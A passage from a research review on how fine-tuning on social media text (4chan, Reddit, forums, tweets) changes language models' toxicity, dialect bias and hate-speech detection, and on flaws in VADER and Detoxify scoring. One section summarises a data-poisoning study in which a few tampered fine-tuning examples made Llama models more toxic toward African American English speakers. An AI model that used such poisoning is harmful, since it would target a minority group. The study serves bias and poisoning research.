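The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The difference after treatment was large for steering and preference training but under two points for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had little effect on this. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up about 10% to 15% of the training text. With larger shares, toxicity became harder to remove again.

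ToxiGen's toxic prompts target 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people, but Li and colleagues pooled the scores. The average does not show whether steering removed most of the abuse of some groups but left much of the abuse of others. The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, where hostility toward these groups may well be uneven.

The result also doesn't justify fine-tuning a finished chatbot on 4chan. Li and colleagues mixed the posts into pre-training alongside about 20 billion tokens of clean text and applied all the treatments afterwards. A developer who adds forum text last has no later stage in which to benefit from the model's clearer internal representation of toxicity.

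### Reddit replies and Reddit votes

Training on Reddit replies can make a model's output ruder even when its task is to calm people down. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer toxic comments in political subreddits. They created 36 versions by varying the model's fine-tuning data and the information in its prompt, then estimated the effect of each component.

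Cima and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 7,500 ordinary comment-and-reply pairs from five political subreddits raised the toxicity of the model's answers. Their estimate, 0.569 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to multiplying a low toxicity score by about 1.8. Fine-tuning on Reddit conversations with human-written interventions against hate speech raised toxicity more, by a factor of about 2.8. A curated set of 500 pairs of hateful messages and responses had no detectable effect. The datasets differed in both size and kind. Combining the two Reddit datasets added less toxicity than their separate estimates would suggest. Cima and colleagues measured the toxicity of the answers as a whole and did not compare it between groups.

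A developer can also use Reddit's votes without training the model on Reddit's text. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) first trained a small Llama model to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. Its predictions were right 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as a reward to train six other models. Each model wrote replies, and training made highly rated replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

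They did this training once with prompts from an ordinary chat dataset and once with Reddit conversations. The reward was the same both times, so the difference in results comes from the conversations. The table gives each base model's toxicity score and how much it changed after each kind of training.

| Model | Base score | Change with ordinary chat | Change with Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
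| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | -0.017 | +0.012 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | -0.030 | +0.010 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | +0.001 | +0.024 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | -0.034 | -0.067 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | -0.018 | -0.034 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | -0.039 | -0.021 |

With ordinary chat, toxicity fell in five of the six models, so Reddit users evidently do not simply upvote abuse. With Reddit conversations, toxicity rose in the Falcon and Llama models and fell in all three Pythia models. Scott and Roberts conclude that direct exposure to Reddit is riskier, but the difference between model families suggests that the starting model matters too. The Llama result needs particular caution because the model that supplied the reward was also a Llama.

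When Scott and Roberts gave the vote predictor the subreddit's name and the time of posting, its predictions improved, but it became worse for training Falcon 1B. The model's toxicity after training on ordinary chat was 0.100, compared with 0.041 without the added information. They suggest that the predictor had learned which subreddits and hours attract votes, which helps to predict scores on Reddit but is little help in judging whether a reply is good.

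#### Stereotypes

*KARMA* also includes a test related to unequal treatment, CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. All six models shifted towards the sentences that contradict stereotypes after training on ordinary chat. Five did so after training on Reddit conversations, while the sixth barely changed.

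Race was an exception. Training on ordinary chat reduced bias about social class more than training on Reddit conversations did, but it did not reduce racial bias. Scott and Roberts infer that the class bias came mostly from reading Reddit and the racial bias from the votes. If they are right, a model can pick up some of Reddit users' prejudices without being trained on their text.

A lower score on this test does not always mean more equal treatment. Five of the six models already had negative scores, meaning they favoured sentences that contradict stereotypes, and Pythia 70M went from -0.192 to -2.070. If zero represents no preference, that model moved much further from neutrality. The test also measures preferences between prepared sentences, and the text a model generates about the same groups may show different preferences.

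### Does bias come from pre-training or fine-tuning?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the idea that a model's stereotypes from pre-training carry over into whatever it does after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model used for classifying text, to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Both tasks allowed them to measure group gaps. For occupations, they used the ratio

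$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{she/her}, y)}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{he/him}, y)}$$

where $y$ is the person's true occupation. A ratio below 1 means that the classifier recognises women in that occupation less often than men.

Changing the model before fine-tuning made little difference to these gaps. Steed and colleagues tried removing gender associations from the pre-trained model, adding random noise to it and skipping pre-training. The classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", however thoroughly they removed the associations. The pattern of gaps across occupations was also nearly the same with and without pre-training (correlation of 0.93).

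The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while a large change in the pre-trained model's bias was associated with a change of about 0.5%. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in the fine-tuning data, the gaps barely changed. They explain that counts are only a rough measure of bias in a dataset, and that removing some biographies does not change how the rest describe people. Deleting posts from the imaginary landlords' forum until tenants and landlords were mentioned equally often could also leave a gap, because the remaining posts about tenants would still be complaints.

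#### Newer tests

More recent work on text-generating models attributes more of the bias to pre-training. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the pre-training data of OLMo 7B with over 3 million texts generated by that model and two instruction-tuned versions. The study counted male and female words in passages about 220 occupations. In the pre-training data, only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The pre-trained model slightly exaggerated this imbalance. Instruction tuning made women more visible overall, but stereotypes about which jobs they do persisted.

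This group gap in generated text concerns how often women appear, not how favourably the text portrays them. As in the Dortmund experiment, the prompts differed in form. The pre-trained model completed statements and the tuned versions answered questions, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the prompts.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise found that instruction tuning did not substantially change models' gender bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped the instruction datasets of two models with different pre-training. The models' biases afterwards depended more on their pre-training than on their instruction data, and the pattern held in two other models. However, the biases tested were errors of judgement, and social biases may behave differently.

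The findings can be reconciled by considering how much each fine-tuning dataset has to do with gender. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies for a task in which gender and occupation were closely connected. General instruction data has much less to do with gender, so fine-tuning on it is less likely to change what a model has already learned about men and women. Similarly, fine-tuning on a forum probably changes what a model has learned about a group more if the forum constantly discusses that group than if it rarely mentions it.

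To test on forums whether the gap between Christians and Muslims comes from the fine-tuning data or from pre-training, researchers could fine-tune two differently pre-trained models separately on ChristianChat and Ummah, then measure the gap in all four resulting models. The fine-tuning data would be the likelier source if the gap depended mainly on the forum, and pre-training would be if it depended mainly on the starting model.

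### Quantity, selection and later safety training

A small amount of text can change a chatbot's general behaviour. Xing and colleagues' models processed about 3.7 million tokens of tweets, roughly a two-hundredth of the maximum in the Dortmund experiment. The effect was not proportional to the share of junk. Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests was almost the same with 20% junk as with none, then rose by about 20 points at 50% and hardly changed after that. Halving the share of junk might therefore remove nearly all of the effect or none of it, depending on the starting share.

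Developers can't assume that a filter designed for one problem will also prevent another. Training on non-toxic pages made GPT-2 less toxic. Fine-tuning on tweets increased harmful compliance, and choosing high-quality tweets did not reduce that increase, but choosing long ones almost eliminated it. Developers also need a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary text, since much of the damage may come from further training itself.

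Safety training seems to work better after exposure to social media text than before it, though no single experiment compared the two orders. Preference training was more effective on Li and colleagues' model when its pre-training had included 4chan. In chatbots that had already had safety training, fine-tuning on tweets, or even on harmless tasks, undid some of its effect. Further training did not fully reverse the harm in Llama 3 8B. When Xing and colleagues gave it ten times as many instruction examples after the junk tweets, its harmful compliance was still 17.4 points above the base model's. Those examples were general-purpose instructions, and preference training aimed at safety might have reduced harmful compliance further.

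On all three questions, there is much less evidence about gaps between groups. Steed and colleagues measured gaps in classifiers, Thaler and colleagues counted men and women, and Scott and Roberts compared prepared sentences. None of them measured how a model's sentiment towards two groups changes as the share of forum text increases. One could measure this directly by running the Dortmund prompts on models fine-tuned with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% NoNewNormal posts, and the rest drawn at random from Reddit.

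## Bias in detecting hate speech and in answering different dialects

A model can treat people unequally without describing any group. A moderation model may delete harmless posts about one group more often than harmless posts about another, and a chatbot may be ruder to users who write in a particular dialect. Researchers detect this by comparing a model's errors across groups, or by changing who seems to be writing and comparing the model's outputs.

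### Hate speech detectors trained on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether political text affects how well a model detects hate speech against different groups. They continued pre-training separate copies of RoBERTa, the classification model that Steed and colleagues also used, on left-leaning subreddits, right-leaning subreddits, left-leaning news and right-leaning news. RoBERTa learns from raw text by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The two Reddit datasets had roughly 800,000 and 930,000 posts. To avoid creating hateful models, they first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text. They mainly wanted to find out whether seemingly clean data could still cause unfairness.

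They then trained each copy, and the original RoBERTa, to tell hateful texts from harmless ones. All five detectors learned from the same labelled examples with the same settings, so apart from chance, any difference between the four copies comes from the partisan text.

That text had little effect on overall performance. Balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones, was 88.74% for the original RoBERTa, 88.78% for the Reddit-left detector and 88.34% for the Reddit-right detector. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, by the group the texts are about.

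| Group | Reddit-left | Reddit-right | News-left | News-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.84 | 88.03 | 89.93 | 88.81 |
| Muslims | 89.90 | 89.26 | 89.98 | 88.68 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 89.96 | 88.43 | 90.19 | 88.91 |
| Jews | 89.50 | 89.00 | 89.85 | 89.74 |
| Asian people | 90.66 | 89.72 | 91.55 | 90.62 |
| Latino people | 91.15 | 89.31 | 91.28 | 89.97 |
| Women | 87.42 | 86.03 | 86.81 | 86.44 |
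| Christians | 87.65 | 87.65 | 87.82 | 89.62 |
| Men | 86.20 | 83.69 | 85.63 | 86.93 |
| White people | 85.13 | 86.86 | 86.22 | 86.35 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, and that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and White people. The news detectors fit this pattern fairly well, but the Reddit detectors do not. Reddit-right did better than Reddit-left only on hate against White people. On hate against men, it scored 2.51 points lower, the largest gap between the two for any group.

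Over repeated runs, the Reddit detectors' balanced accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points either way. Feng and colleagues don't report this variation for individual groups, where it would be larger because each group has fewer texts. If the 64,000 test texts in one version of their dataset were divided equally among the ten groups, the margin of error for a difference between two detectors would be about 1.1 points. The Reddit differences exceed this rough margin for six groups (Black people, Latino people, LGBTQ+ people, White people, women and men) but not for the other four. However, the groups probably differ in size, which would make the margin wider for the smaller ones.

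#### False alarms and missed hate

Accuracy combines two kinds of error: flagging a harmless text and missing a hateful one. Feng and colleagues also report precision $p$, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall $r$, the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. About 30% of the texts in their dataset are hateful. In 1,000 texts with that share, the expected numbers of errors are

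$$\text{missed} = 300\,(1-r), \qquad \text{false alarms} = 300\,r\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The next table applies these formulas to the Reddit detectors.

| Group | False alarms: left | False alarms: right | Missed: left | Missed: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 62 | 81 | 39 | 38 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 59 | 75 | 44 | 45 |
| Muslims | 61 | 76 | 41 | 32 |
| Women | 63 | 81 | 65 | 60 |
| Men | 60 | 78 | 78 | 86 |
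| White people | 73 | 48 | 72 | 81 |

Reddit-right caught about as much hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people as Reddit-left did, and more against Muslims. It was less accurate for these groups because it flagged more harmless texts. It was more accurate on texts about White people, despite missing more hate, because it flagged far fewer harmless ones. A platform that used Reddit-right would therefore delete more harmless posts about Black people, perhaps including their own discussions of racism, while leaving about as much anti-Black hate online.

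The table also shows why equal accuracy is a poor definition of fairness. Reddit-right's accuracy differed by only 1.17 points between texts about Black people and White people, compared with 4.71 points for Reddit-left. Yet Reddit-right raised 81 false alarms on texts about Black people and 48 on texts about White people, and it missed twice as much hate against White people as against Black people.

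#### How clean text can cause unequal errors

Text can associate a group with wrongdoing without insulting anyone. Suppose that members of the imaginary landlords' forum politely mention damage or unpaid rent whenever they mention tenants. Training on their posts moves the model's internal representation of "tenants" closer to its representation of wrongdoing. When the model then learns from labelled examples that accusations often accompany hate, it begins to treat the word "tenants" alone as evidence of hate. It becomes more likely to wrongly flag "The tenants are moving out on Friday" than the same sentence about landlords. Filtering out abusive posts does not remove this association.

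Feng and colleagues similarly blame subtle imbalances in nontoxic text, but they did not trace the errors to particular posts. Their filter could also have contributed if it wrongly removed more harmless posts about some groups than about others.

It is also unclear whether the left-leaning text improved the detectors or the right-leaning text made them worse, because Feng and colleagues did not report the original RoBERTa's accuracy by group. They also collected posts from non-political subreddits but did not test a hate speech detector trained on them, which would have shown how much of the effect came from Reddit text in general.

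Combining the partisan detectors' predictions raised balanced accuracy to 90.21%, higher than any single detector's. Feng and colleagues do not say whether combining them also made the errors more equal.

### Testing models with matched dialects

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. "She be working", for example, means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. Many but not all African Americans use this variety, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes that it often signals cultural identity.

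To compare how a model treats African American English and standard American English, researchers use matched prompts, which express the same meaning in both dialects. Otherwise, differences in subject between posts could distort the results. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners rate a speaker's character from recordings in different dialects or languages. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models by replacing the recordings with written text.

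Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 matched pairs of tweets. Earlier researchers had selected tweets that a statistical model classified as African American English with 99.9% confidence, then paid people to rewrite them in standard English. The match is imperfect because rewriting a tweet can change its tone as well as its dialect.

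Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini) rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Kondapally and colleagues then calculated an effect size for each trait:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of the standard tweet's score minus the matching dialect tweet's score, and $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

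All three models gave the standard tweets higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The effect size was medium for articulateness (about 0.59 to 0.69) and negligible for determination. Bias usually grew when the models rated both tweets of a pair side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes increased by an average of 52%. Marcuzzi and colleagues found a similar increase when they made models choose between two named groups.

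#### Why templates can miss dialect bias

According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt named them, but negative ones when only the dialect implied the writer's race. The contrast was especially strong in newer models trained on human feedback. A template test like the Dortmund one, which names every group, would miss the bias triggered by dialect alone.

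Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect did not remove the bias. In the side-by-side test, it increased the effect sizes for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The two studies' results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different prompts and labels, and naming a dialect differs from naming a race.

Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the fine-tuned model rated tweets separately, effect sizes fell for half of the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. In the side-by-side test, effect sizes fell for four traits and rose for eight. Reducing bias in one kind of test can leave it unchanged or make it worse in another.

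#### Possible sources in training

None of these models was fine-tuned on text from a particular online community, so the results do not show how social media text affects the bias. Other studies suggest two ways training could produce it.

African American English is rare in training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that it makes up an estimated 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets and that filters remove a disproportionate share of it. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested gave standard English continuations a higher probability than dialect ones, even when the preceding text was in African American English. Results varied when the models instead chose between a standard English and a dialect continuation of a dialect text. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time.

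Second, preference training can penalise African American English. This training often relies on a reward model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American English than when it was in standard English. The models often scored dialect text lower and favoured replies in standard English even when the prompt was in the dialect.

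Fine-tuning on a forum where many people write in African American English would probably make a model more likely to produce the dialect. These studies don't establish whether it would also make the model judge the dialect's speakers more fairly.

### Chatbots trained on Twitter conversations

An early study measured how models trained on social media reply to different dialects. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, trained two chatbots on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. One wrote its own replies, and the other chose from 500,000 existing ones. They gave each chatbot 300,000 pairs of messages that differed only in certain words, such as "this" and "dis".

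| Chatbot | Measure | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes replies | Offensive replies | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Writes replies | Unpleasant words per reply | 0.081 | 0.134 |
| Chooses replies | Offensive replies | 12.4% | 16.4% |
| Chooses replies | Unpleasant words per reply | 0.123 | 0.171 |

With so many messages, even the one-point difference in offensive replies is statistically significant. The four-point difference for the chatbot that chose its replies matters more in practice, because it means about a third more offensive replies for the same message.

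The test imitates the dialect only crudely. Liu and colleagues replaced words and phrases using a list, with "supafly" standing in for "very good", but did not change the grammar. Real speakers rarely write like that, so the results mainly show how the chatbots respond to certain spellings and slang.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the training data would reduce the gap. For each exchange containing a word on their list, they added a copy that replaced the word with its counterpart in the other dialect. They then retrained the chatbot that writes its own replies. Its rates of offensive replies became almost equal, at 23.7% for standard English and 23.6% for the dialect. This is good evidence that the gap came from associations in the Twitter data, at least for the words on the list. Beyond that, the results don't indicate how a modern chatbot would behave, because these older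 chatbots had no pre-training or preference training.

### A small number of tampered examples

A few tampered examples in a fine-tuning dataset may be enough to make a modern chatbot's replies to dialect speakers more toxic. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested this in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* by adding 4 to 200 such examples to Dolly, the set of ordinary tasks that Hawkins and colleagues used. These examples associated African American English with hostile stereotypes. The table gives the toxicity of two Llama 3.2 models' replies to matched prompts, as Detoxify scores apparently multiplied by 100.

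| Clean examples | Tampered examples | 1B: dialect | 1B: standard | 3B: dialect | 3B: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| About 4,000 | 40 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
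| 15,000 | 200 | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Replies to the dialect were more toxic than replies to standard English in every row for both models, including the row without tampering. With 200 tampered examples among 4,000, the gap grew to more than 12 points in the smaller model and more than 30 in the larger one. Replies to standard English also became more toxic in that case.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the larger model, the dialect score was 16.58 with 50 tampered examples and 1.45 with 100. Abbas and colleagues suggest that complex interactions may explain such changes, but the table apparently reports one training run per setting, so chance is another plausible explanation. They also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the larger and smaller models each had the higher dialect score in three of the six rows with tampering.

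Two other models gave similarly mixed results. With 200 tampered examples among 15,000, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 24.1 for the dialect and 1.9 for standard English, but fewer tampered examples had little effect. Every amount tested affected Mistral 7B, whose dialect scores ranged from 5.5 to 20.0. Qwen sometimes replied in Chinese, which lowered its measured toxicity.

The experiment also lacks a model trained on all 15,000 clean examples. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Dolly alone made several chatbots more toxic, so the tampering may not have caused all of the increase in the last three rows.

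Toxicity scores may have missed much of the harm. Abbas and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it flagged racial stereotypes in 34% of Qwen's replies to the dialect after only four tampered examples, although the replies' average toxicity was 0.75. But the paper gives no comparable percentage for the untampered Qwen model or for replies to standard English, so the figure does not show that the tampering caused the stereotypes or that dialect speakers received more of them.

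Forum posts that nobody has tampered with could contain the same association. If users of a forum regularly insulted people who wrote in African American English, a model trained on posts and replies could learn to do so too. The 200 examples were 1.3% of the 15,000 in the training set. In a forum dataset of two million pairs, like several in the Dortmund experiment, the same share would be about 26,000 pairs. To test this on real forum data, researchers would need to count the insulting replies to African American English and vary their number.

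### Languages other than English

There is little comparable evidence from other languages. Chang and Bergen limited their survey of over 250 studies to English and acknowledged that language research focuses too heavily on it. No study considered here fine-tuned the same base model on text from several non-English communities and compared what the resulting models wrote about different groups.

The closest evidence comes from *COLD* (2022), which introduced a dataset of 37,480 Chinese texts about race, gender and region, labelled as offensive or not, and used it to test several Chinese models. A general-purpose model called CPM-Generate produced offensive text in response to 32.1% of prompts from the dataset. Two chatbots trained on cleaned conversations, CDialGPT and EVA, did so for about 12.8% and 10.8%. The cleaning may have helped, but the chatbots' replies were also less than half as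 long, which left less room for offensive content.

*COLD* reports a difference between groups only for the general-purpose model, which generated more toxic text about feminists and Black men than about teenage girls. Its rates for the chatbots are averages across all groups, so they do not show whether training on conversations reduced offensive text equally for every group.

Later studies found group differences in Chinese models without testing the effect of social media training. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) found that pre-trained models showed more hostility to groups described as outsiders than favour to groups described as their own. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) asked six models to estimate how common various stereotypes are, and all six gave higher estimates for stereotypes about the target groups than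 for those about comparison groups. Rewriting the prompts with internet slang and emoji did not increase the estimates, possibly because the models treated informal wording as a sign of bias and answered more cautiously. Training a model on posts in the same style could have a different effect.

#### Why American categories transfer badly

An experiment in *COLD* shows that translated English data is not enough to train a detector for Chinese. A detector trained on 59,000 English comments translated into Chinese was 91% accurate on similar translated comments, but only 60% accurate on the original Chinese texts. Labelling every text as harmless would have scored about the same. A detector trained on the Chinese data was 81% accurate on those texts, and adding the translated comments to its training data did not improve it. Translation errors probably explain some of the difference, as do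 insults and references that exist in only one of the languages.

The groups that face prejudice also differ between cultures. Lan, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *McBE*, a Chinese bias test with 12 categories and 82 subcategories, that categories based on North American culture do not fully fit other cultures. In *COLD*, for example, prejudice about people's home region is a main category alongside race and gender. None of the 15 groups in the Dortmund experiment is defined by region, so its prompts would miss this prejudice in a model trained on a Chinese forum.

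Even a category that exists in both the United States and China can have a different meaning in each. Christians are a majority in the United States but a small minority in China, while Asian people are a minority in the United States and nearly the whole population of China. A gap between Christians and Muslims, or between Asian and White people, therefore does not describe the same social relationship in both countries. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their references to minorities reflect an American context.

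Dialect tests need local comparisons too. Kondapally and colleagues describe a study by Bui and colleagues in which models associated some German dialects with more negative traits than standard German. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends matched testing to Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, with 260 sentences in each variety and questions about housing. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them. Generating the sentences with a model makes it easier to keep the meaning constant, but they may not match how Nigerians write. Posts from Nigerian forums, translated by people who use both varieties, would avoid that problem.

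## Errors in sentiment and toxicity scores

Studies of community models mostly measure a group gap as a difference between automatic scores, so an error in the scoring can look like an attitude in the model. Let $\bar{e}_a$ be a tool's average error on texts about group $a$, and let $G(a,b)$ be the gap that perfect scoring would give. The gap a study reports is then

$$\hat{G}(a,b) = G(a,b) + (\bar{e}_a - \bar{e}_b)$$

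A tool that scores every text 0.1 too low still gives the right gap between groups. If it scores only the texts about one group 0.1 too low, it can create a gap where none exists or hide a real one. Subtracting the base model's gap from the fine-tuned model's removes the error only if the error is the same in both models' scores. For example, if the tool lowers a text's score each time the word "gay" appears, the error is larger for a model whose replies repeat the word more often, and fine-tuning can change how often they do.

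### VADER's word list and rules

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built the *VADER* word list from more than 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms. Ten online workers rated each from -4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept about 7,500 entries, dropping those with an average rating of exactly zero and those on which the raters disagreed widely. "Good" has a rating of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5. A word not on the list counts as zero.

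VADER then adjusts the ratings using a few rules. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation for one version, an intensifier such as "very" strengthens a rating by 0.293, capital letters strengthen it by 0.733, and a negation multiplies it by -0.74, so "not good" comes to -1.41. When a sentence contains "but", VADER halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. It then adds up the ratings and rescales the total.

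On a set of tweets, scores from the sentiment tool VADER had a correlation of 0.881 with the average judgement of 20 people, almost the same as a single human rater's 0.888. But a tool can be accurate on tweets in general and still make larger errors on texts about one group.

One of Wald and Pfahler's printed examples shows how badly a single score can go wrong. Asked for its opinion on women, the WallStreetBets model used a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, applied it to women more than men, and added that one of the men might help a woman understand. VADER scored the reply at 0.649, which is strongly positive. Two harmless words account for the whole score. "Like", from "I feel like", has a rating of 1.5, which "but" reduces to 0.75. "Help" has a rating of 1.7, which "but" raises to 2.55. The total is 3.3, and

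$$\frac{3.3}{\sqrt{3.3^2 + 15}} = 0.649$$

The slur, which appears in the plural, added nothing. Detoxify did notice the abuse and gave the same reply a toxicity score of 0.826.

#### Identity words

Wald and Pfahler warn that some names for groups receive a score on their own, but they do not make clear which tools score which words. VADER can be checked using the replies printed in their paper and in Wald's thesis. In each row below, the ratings of a few words are enough to reproduce the published score. This calculation is new and was not reported by Wald.

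| Reply about | Identity words in the reply | Ratings that reproduce the score | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people | poor, rich | "rich" 2.6 (twice), "poor" -2.1 (twice), a swear word -2.5 (twice), "stop" -1.2 | -5.2 | -0.802 |
| African Americans | Black, white | "stupid" -2.4, "poor" -2.1 | -4.5 | -0.758 |
| Chinese people | Chinese | "stupid" -2.4, a swear word -2.5, "like" 1.5 | -3.4 | -0.660 |
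| Gay people | gay | "kill" -3.7, "created" 1.0, exclamation mark -0.292 | -2.992 | -0.611 |
| Trans people | transgender | "distract" -1.2 | -1.2 | -0.296 |

VADER appears to score the words "Black", "white", "Chinese", "gay" and "transgender" as zero. Two unseen ratings could cancel out in one row, but this is unlikely to happen in every row. VADER therefore does not seem to lower a reply's score merely because it contains the word "gay". Too few replies are printed to check all the labels in the experiment.

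The last row also shows how much the list leaves out. The reply claims that a church started "the whole transgender thing" to divert attention from child abuse by its own members, but "distract" was the only word that affected its score.

The words "poor" and "rich" themselves affect the sentiment score. An otherwise neutral reply scores -0.477 if it contains "poor" once and 0.557 if it contains "rich" once. If about 41% of GPT-Neo's replies had repeated the word from the prompt once and been otherwise neutral, that repetition alone would have produced the model's entire gap of 0.420 between rich and poor people. This is only a rough guide, because many prompts used other labels, such as "unemployed" and "wealthy".

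Repetition can even give a negative score to a sentence that sympathizes with poor people. The COVID model generated the sentence "Poor people were the real victims of COVID-19, not the rich." VADER scores "poor" at -2.1, and "not" changes the score of "rich" from 2.6 to -1.92. Those two words alone give a score of -0.72.

Other sentiment tools treat identity words differently. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, tested TextBlob on sentences about a neighbour. It scored "a tall person" at 0, "a black person" at -0.16 and "a blind person" at -0.50. Some companies appear to have fixed the problem word by word. According to *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), tools from Google and Amazon seem to give no weight to a list of queer identity terms. This doesn't help people whose identities are not on the list.

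### Detoxify and Perspective

Detoxify is a classifier trained on labelled comments and doesn't use a word list. It can account for phrases and word order, but it can also treat any word that often appears in abusive comments as a sign of abuse.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, a tool similar to Detoxify that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Detoxify's training comments come from three competitions that Jigsaw ran, so the two tools are based on the same idea of toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The labelling instructions were looser and let raters mark a comment as toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect.

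#### Polite hostility

A toxicity definition based on rudeness suits some forums better than others. When Wald asked the Ummah model about gay people, it replied that it thought it had read on "islam qa" that this was "not okay" and that the punishment was stoning to death, but might have misread it. Detoxify scored this reply 0.0409 for toxicity, below GPT-Neo's average of 0.060 for all groups. It scored a reply from the Cryptocurrency model 0.998. That reply boasted of being rich, told the user to stop being poor, and contained two swear words.

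This ranking is reasonable for rudeness but badly wrong for hostility to a group. VADER was not much better on the stoning reply, which it scored at -0.315. The word "best" in the pious opening phrase (3.2) outweighed "death" (-2.9).

Hartmann and colleagues report the same weakness in Perspective, which systematically misses hate that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. This complicates comparisons between communities. The Ummah model's low toxicity scores may partly reflect polite wording, and politely contemptuous text about one group could score nearly the same as respectful text about another.

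#### Harmless words that raise the score

Classifiers can also make the opposite error and score harmless sentences about some groups as toxic. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A classifier can learn to do this if most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults. Wald and Pfahler suggest that a similar error could explain the high toxicity scores for gay people in all seven models.

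Detoxify may therefore exaggerate hostility to gay people in replies that merely repeat the word and understate it in replies like the one about stoning. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out. Their balance depends on how a community writes, so it can change with fine-tuning.

VADER treats several swear words as intensifiers, so putting one before "beautiful" raises the compliment's sentiment score. But Detoxify, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention. Fine-tuning on posts from a forum where people swear affectionately could therefore raise both the sentiment and toxicity scores of a model's output.

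#### Dialect and disability

Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that toxicity classifiers are more likely to flag African American English, and Hartmann and colleagues cite later work that found the same pattern. In tests of how chatbots reply to users who write in African American English, replies in the same dialect could score as more toxic because of the dialect alone. Part of the gap in such tests may therefore come from the classifier.

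Venkit and Wilson measured disability-related errors more directly. They took 141 sentences about disability from Twitter and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with words from four lists. The table gives average scores from VADER and two versions of Detoxify, one of which was trained on data from a competition on reducing bias against identity groups.

| Words inserted | VADER sentiment | Detoxify, original | Detoxify, bias-reduction data |
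|---|---|---|---|
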